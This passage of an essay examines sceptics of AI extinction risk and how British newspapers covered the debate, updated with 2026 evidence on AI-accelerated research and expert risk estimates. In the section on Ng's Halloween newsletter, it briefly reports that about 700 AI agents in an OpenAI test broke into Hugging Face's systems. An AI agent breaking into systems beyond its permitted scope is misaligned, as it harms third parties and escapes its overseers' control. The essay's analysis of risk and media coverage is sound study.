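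Some of the work was already possible in 2015, when the research agenda that accompanied the open letter listed problems to study. Dafoe and Russell noted that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had clearly stated the problem of giving machines the right objectives, and that nobody had solved it. That could mean that researchers should start early, or that early research achieves little.

Ng thought the money would be better spent on other problems, mainly unemployment. In March 2016 he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years", and he suggested that governments might pay people to study. Lawrence also wanted nearer harms to get attention. But Ng gave no figures for spending on the distant danger, so he could not show that it was too much. At the conference he was more relaxed, and did not object to other people "starting committees to study this", as long as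 he did not have to join one.

Even some of the sceptics whom journalists quoted most did not accept Ng's conclusion. Alexander quotes LeCun as saying that people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very far off.

### The timing premise in 2026

None of Etzioni's 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right, because that period ended in March 2026 without it. Ng's estimate of "hundreds of years" looks much less accurate.

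METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

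Part of Good's loop now exists, since AI is helping people build better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. On a rough reading, AI supplies 0.7/1.7, or about 40%, of the current pace. That is a large share, but Bostrom's crossover point requires more than half.

The estimate is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

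Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas research requires judgement about what to try next. METR tested some of that judgement as part of a wider study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

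Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nonetheless all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would come close to superintelligence.

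Their forecasts have moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines that August. The sharp change came in November, and METR's assessment was the largest single reason. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast, such a large speed-up by then had less than a 4% chance, and the group has not settled why its model was wrong. Its new dates could be wrong too, but even a fifty-year error would still put superintelligence well within this century.

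Some people still defend the premise that superintelligence is far off. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to build such machines or whether they are possible. He called self-improving AI a "warmed-over" idea from the 1960s. Two months later, METR published evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Newport could still reply that faster work on well-defined tasks will not supply the missing ideas, and the models' poor results on judgement give that reply some support.

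### Does a nearer arrival make catastrophe likely?

Ng could be wrong about how far off superintelligence is and still be right that there will be no catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence by a given date is the chance that superintelligence arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Faster research makes arrival by that date more likely, but it affects the chance that superintelligence then causes a catastrophe mainly by leaving less time to prepare.

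METR judged timing and danger separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Experts remain very far apart on the overall risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. According to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026), Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports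 an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of more than 10% in the next ten years alone, over a million times higher than Ng's.

Doubts about timing would have to be extreme to produce a figure as low as Ng's. If superintelligence had just a 1% chance of arriving this century, and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it did, the risk would be one in 10,000, a thousand times his estimate. Ng must therefore be almost certain that superintelligence will not arrive this century, almost certain that people could control it, or very confident of both.

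In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Companies may well have that motive, but it does not show that the warnings are false. That motive is also a poor explanation for the latest wave of warnings, which Constantin traces to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

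Ng was milder in late October, in the opening letter of *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of his company's newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that AI's power "means our community has real problems to solve", though he again complained of fear-mongering. An unsigned article below the letter describes how about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It recommends better engineering and safety practices rather than a pause in development. These practices include isolating test environments and training agents to stop when they cannot finish a task within the rules. In 2015 Ng had not known how to work productively on the problem of dangerous AI, and some of the work the article recommends would have been hard to do before such agents existed.

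## Did the sceptics become more or less prominent?

Nobody appears to have counted the sceptical articles about superintelligence in the Guardian and Observer, so any claim that they became more or less common is an inference from indirect evidence. Fast and Horvitz (2017) did a similar study of the New York Times, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered articles that mentioned AI between January 1986 and June 2016. They paid people to record how optimistic or pessimistic each mention was, and whether it expressed a particular hope or fear, such as "losing control of AI". A count for the two British papers would also need a category for articles that raise that fear in order to reject it.

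### Atkinson's list

*'The Robots are Coming!'* (Atkinson, 2017), by Paul Atkinson, a design historian at Sheffield Hallam University, is the closest thing to an inventory of the Guardian and Observer's coverage. It lists 34 "significant articles" on AI that they published over about 18 months. Atkinson wrote that most of the recent coverage, in which he included several books, admired AI's potential but expressed serious concern about its effect on the social order.

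He called his search "a quick look" and gave no rule for deciding which articles were significant. He was also arguing that people have feared computers for as long as computers have existed (his title echoes a magazine article of 1953), so he may have noticed worried articles more readily than cheerful ones.

Atkinson's 34 articles are clearly a small selection of the coverage. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used a keyword search to collect 1,249 Guardian articles from January 2010 to May 2021, or about nine a month. At that average rate, the months Atkinson covered would have produced roughly 180 articles, though the real figure could be higher or lower.

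Atkinson's list of 34 articles omits a June 2016 Guardian article by Tim Adams, based on a conversation with Bostrom. He also left out an August 2016 Observer article with the reassuring headline "AI could be A-OK", although it is in his bibliography. The earliest article he lists is from 13 June 2015, the day after Lawrence's appeared, so he also missed Winfield, Seth and Bryson. His list therefore cannot show whether sceptics were more common before or after that date.

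It is more useful as a guide to subjects. Thirty-two of the headlines have a full date, the last of them 26 February 2017, which makes the period nearer 20 months than 18. They divide roughly like this:

| Subject of the headline | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 10 | "Will a robot be doing your job in 2050?" |
| Driverless cars | 4 | "Why the driverless future could turn into a nightmare" |
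| Machine takeover, or fear of AI in general | 3 | "Before the end of this century, robots will have taken over" |
| Care | 2 | "Who will care for us in the future?" |
| Games | 2 | "All systems Go in a win for artificial intelligence" |
| Other or unclear | 11 | "How bots ruin everything" |

Jobs are by far the most common subject, and fewer than one headline in ten is about takeover. Sorting the headlines involved some guesswork. "The rise of the robots" and "Not sci-fi any more" are in the last row because either could introduce almost anything. A third ambiguous headline, "Humanity's biggest fear is becoming irrelevant", is one of the two without a full date. Counting all three as takeover stories would raise the takeover total to six, still well short of ten. The three takeover headlines in the table all date from 2016, but so do 22 of the 32 headlines, so there is no sign of a trend.

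A headline's subject doesn't reliably show the writer's opinion. "Rise of the machines is a jobs creator – not destroyer" belongs in the jobs row, although it contradicts the usual fear that machines will destroy jobs. Two of the takeover headlines are questions and the third is in quotation marks, so none of them commits the paper to predicting a takeover. Any of those articles might have given a sceptic half a page or no space at all.

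Naughton, the columnist among the sceptics, wrote four of the 34 pieces, and no one wrote more. He was still writing about AI, but apparently not about extinction. Judging by the headlines, his subjects were what robots read, whether people will ever really talk with machines, threats to liberal democracy, and a tax on robots.

### AlphaGo in the news

Some of the coverage in early 2016 followed the success of AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's company DeepMind. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in autumn 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Atkinson quotes an Observer profile from February 2016 as saying that most researchers had expected a machine to need at least another decade to master the game.

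On 18 March, days after the match ended, the Guardian published a comment piece by the writer Tom Chatfield headed "How much should we fear the rise of artificial intelligence?" The date suggests that AlphaGo prompted it. People who were worried could point out that AI had progressed faster than forecast, while sceptics could reply that AlphaGo could only play Go.

Atkinson wrote that each time a machine wins something or a driverless car makes headlines, people make new predictions of imminent job losses. So news that seemed to be about machine intelligence could become news about work.

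### Who got a hearing

The strongest evidence that sceptics had trouble being heard comes from a study of the people who issued the warnings. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2018) traces how famous scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs promoted the idea of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and how their statements in the press influenced policy documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Galanos calls them "expanding experts" because they had undeniable expertise in one field but were speaking about another. AI experts were largely absent from the debates.

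Some journalists made the same complaint at the time. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticised "shrill headlines" that kept quoting Musk and Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher.

The Guardian and Observer gave some space to experts, since Winfield, Bryson and Lawrence all worked on AI or robots and all appeared between August 2014 and June 2015. Experts were on both sides. Russell, the textbook author, was one of the three scientists who had joined Hawking in warning readers of the Independent.

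In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos suggested that many of the critics were researchers in symbolic AI, an older tradition that relies on explicit rules. These researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up after periods of hype, and they often attacked discussion of existential risk. That motive is believable, but it does not fit the best-known sceptics of these years, Ng, LeCun and Lawrence, who all worked in machine learning, the rival tradition.

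A survey of the British press in Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023) is consistent with Galanos's history. Nerlich searched a newspaper database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found about 200 in British papers between 2007 and June 2023. Musk's name appeared more often from 2015, alongside those of Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. Nerlich thought the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt was "a lone voice" in increasingly alarmist coverage. He said in the Guardian on 22 January 2015 that a program need not be clever to be an existential risk. He compared such programs to Ebola and HIV, which cannot reflect on anything but do enormous damage by copying themselves.

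He was less isolated than that suggests. Seth's article had appeared seven weeks earlier, and Bryson's comments came less than three weeks later. Nerlich's search would have missed any article without the exact phrase "existential risk", and people who think the risk is imaginary have less reason to use the phrase than people who warn about it. A search like hers therefore tends to make sceptics look rarer than they were.

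In studies of AI coverage as a whole, by contrast, neither side of the extinction debate is prominent. Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*, published in December 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Journalists relied on industry sources almost twice as often as academic ones. Musk appeared in 12% of articles, but not necessarily in connection with extinction risk, since he also made cars and rockets.

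Atkinson's impression of widespread concern is hard to reconcile with these results, or with *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), which reviewed earlier research and found that most studies had judged AI coverage to be positive overall. The most likely explanation is that Atkinson was picking out long features and comment pieces, while the larger studies also included short reports about new phones.

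None of these researchers separated sceptical sources from alarmed ones, so a professor who calls superintelligence a fantasy and one who fears it would both count as "academia".

### Gained, lost or crowded out?

The evidence that sceptics became more prominent is weak. It consists of a few articles published after mid-2015 whose headlines sound calm or doubtful, such as "AI could be A-OK", and the possibility that Chatfield and others answered their own questions with "not much".

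Rather more evidence suggests that the sceptics became less prominent. Four of the five sceptics with known links to the two papers appeared in them before Atkinson's list begins, and none of those four is on it. Nerlich and Galanos both describe a debate in which famous people who were alarmed became more prominent. But the list of known sceptics is incomplete, and would leave out someone who wrote one sceptical piece in late 2016 and never mentioned it again.

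The third possibility, that coverage moved to other subjects and left less room for both sides, fits the evidence best. The headlines in Atkinson's list are mostly about work, cars and other everyday matters. In the four outlets Nguyen and Hekman studied (the Guardian, the New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo), AI was mainly a research topic or a cultural theme until about 2013, then spread quickly into business, politics and health. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. More than half of all the articles they studied mentioned at least one of four data-related risks, most commonly biased data.

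However, their figures don't support the idea that work took over as the main topic. They classed only 93 of 3,098 articles (3%) as mainly about the automation of labour, whereas nearly a third of Atkinson's dated headlines are about jobs and the economy. Their list of risks also did not include extinction, so they could not have detected a decline in stories about it.

"Less room" can mean fewer articles or a smaller share of coverage. Suppose a paper publishes 20 articles on AI in one year, four of them about extinction, and 80 a few years later, eight of them about extinction. The number of extinction stories has doubled, but their share has fallen from 20% to 10%. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, so sceptics and alarmists could both have appeared more often while making up a smaller share of it.

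Lawrence had asked newspapers to write about personal data and regulation, so if attention did move there, he got what he wanted and would have had less to write about. There is no evidence that he caused the change, which probably had more to do with companies putting AI into products that people used. Naughton was still a sceptic, though of another kind. In his blog post *How our view of AI is skewed by industry hype*, he called the Reuters Institute's findings "really valuable".

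### Sceptics since ChatGPT

The risk of human extinction from AI returned to the news after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the following six months, and that journalists linked AI more closely with danger. Horváthová found 196 relevant articles in the British press from the same six months (*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, dissertation, London School of Economics, 2025). Most mentioned extinction only in passing, and their attitudes ranged from support for the warning to criticism of it.

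Horváthová examined five of the articles closely, two of them by sceptics. In the Guardian, the novelist Stephen Marche called the talk of extinction silly, a distraction and a kind of advertising for technology companies. Shadbolt, writing in the Times with the philosopher John Tasioulas, argued that people were still in control. Horváthová picked the five for their variety, so two out of five is not an estimate of how common sceptics were. She also says that she opposes the focus on distant dangers. Still, the two articles show that Lawrence's complaint about distraction and Bryson's confidence in human control both lasted into 2023.

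By 2026 the argument about who deserves a hearing had reversed. That October, the science writer Philip Ball wrote *We're all going to die, but not from AI* for Prospect magazine in response to the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Ball thought it odd that a junior researcher had set off a panic by repeating warnings that Bostrom and Hawking had made years before. He was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where the claims came from. They assumed that the people who build AI must know best, and he thought the industry had encouraged this with a myth about brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand.

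Ball wrote that the real counter-argument was about framing, not numbers or probabilities. Unlike Ng's argument, his did not depend on how remote the danger was, so the recent evidence of faster progress does not weaken it.

In 2015 sceptics complained that Musk and Hawking did not work on AI, whereas Ball complains that Coxon and his colleagues do. Both are good reasons to check what someone says, since outsiders may not understand the technology and insiders may have an interest in exaggerating its power. But together these objections would disqualify nearly everybody, and neither affects whether a capable machine with badly chosen goals would be dangerous.

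One way round the problem is to survey many researchers instead of quoting a few. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers were very different from the headlines about extinction. This supports Ball's suspicion that the press has let a few people speak for the field. But the question asked only for each person's greatest worry, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% but worried more about disinformation would not have been counted as concerned about extinction.
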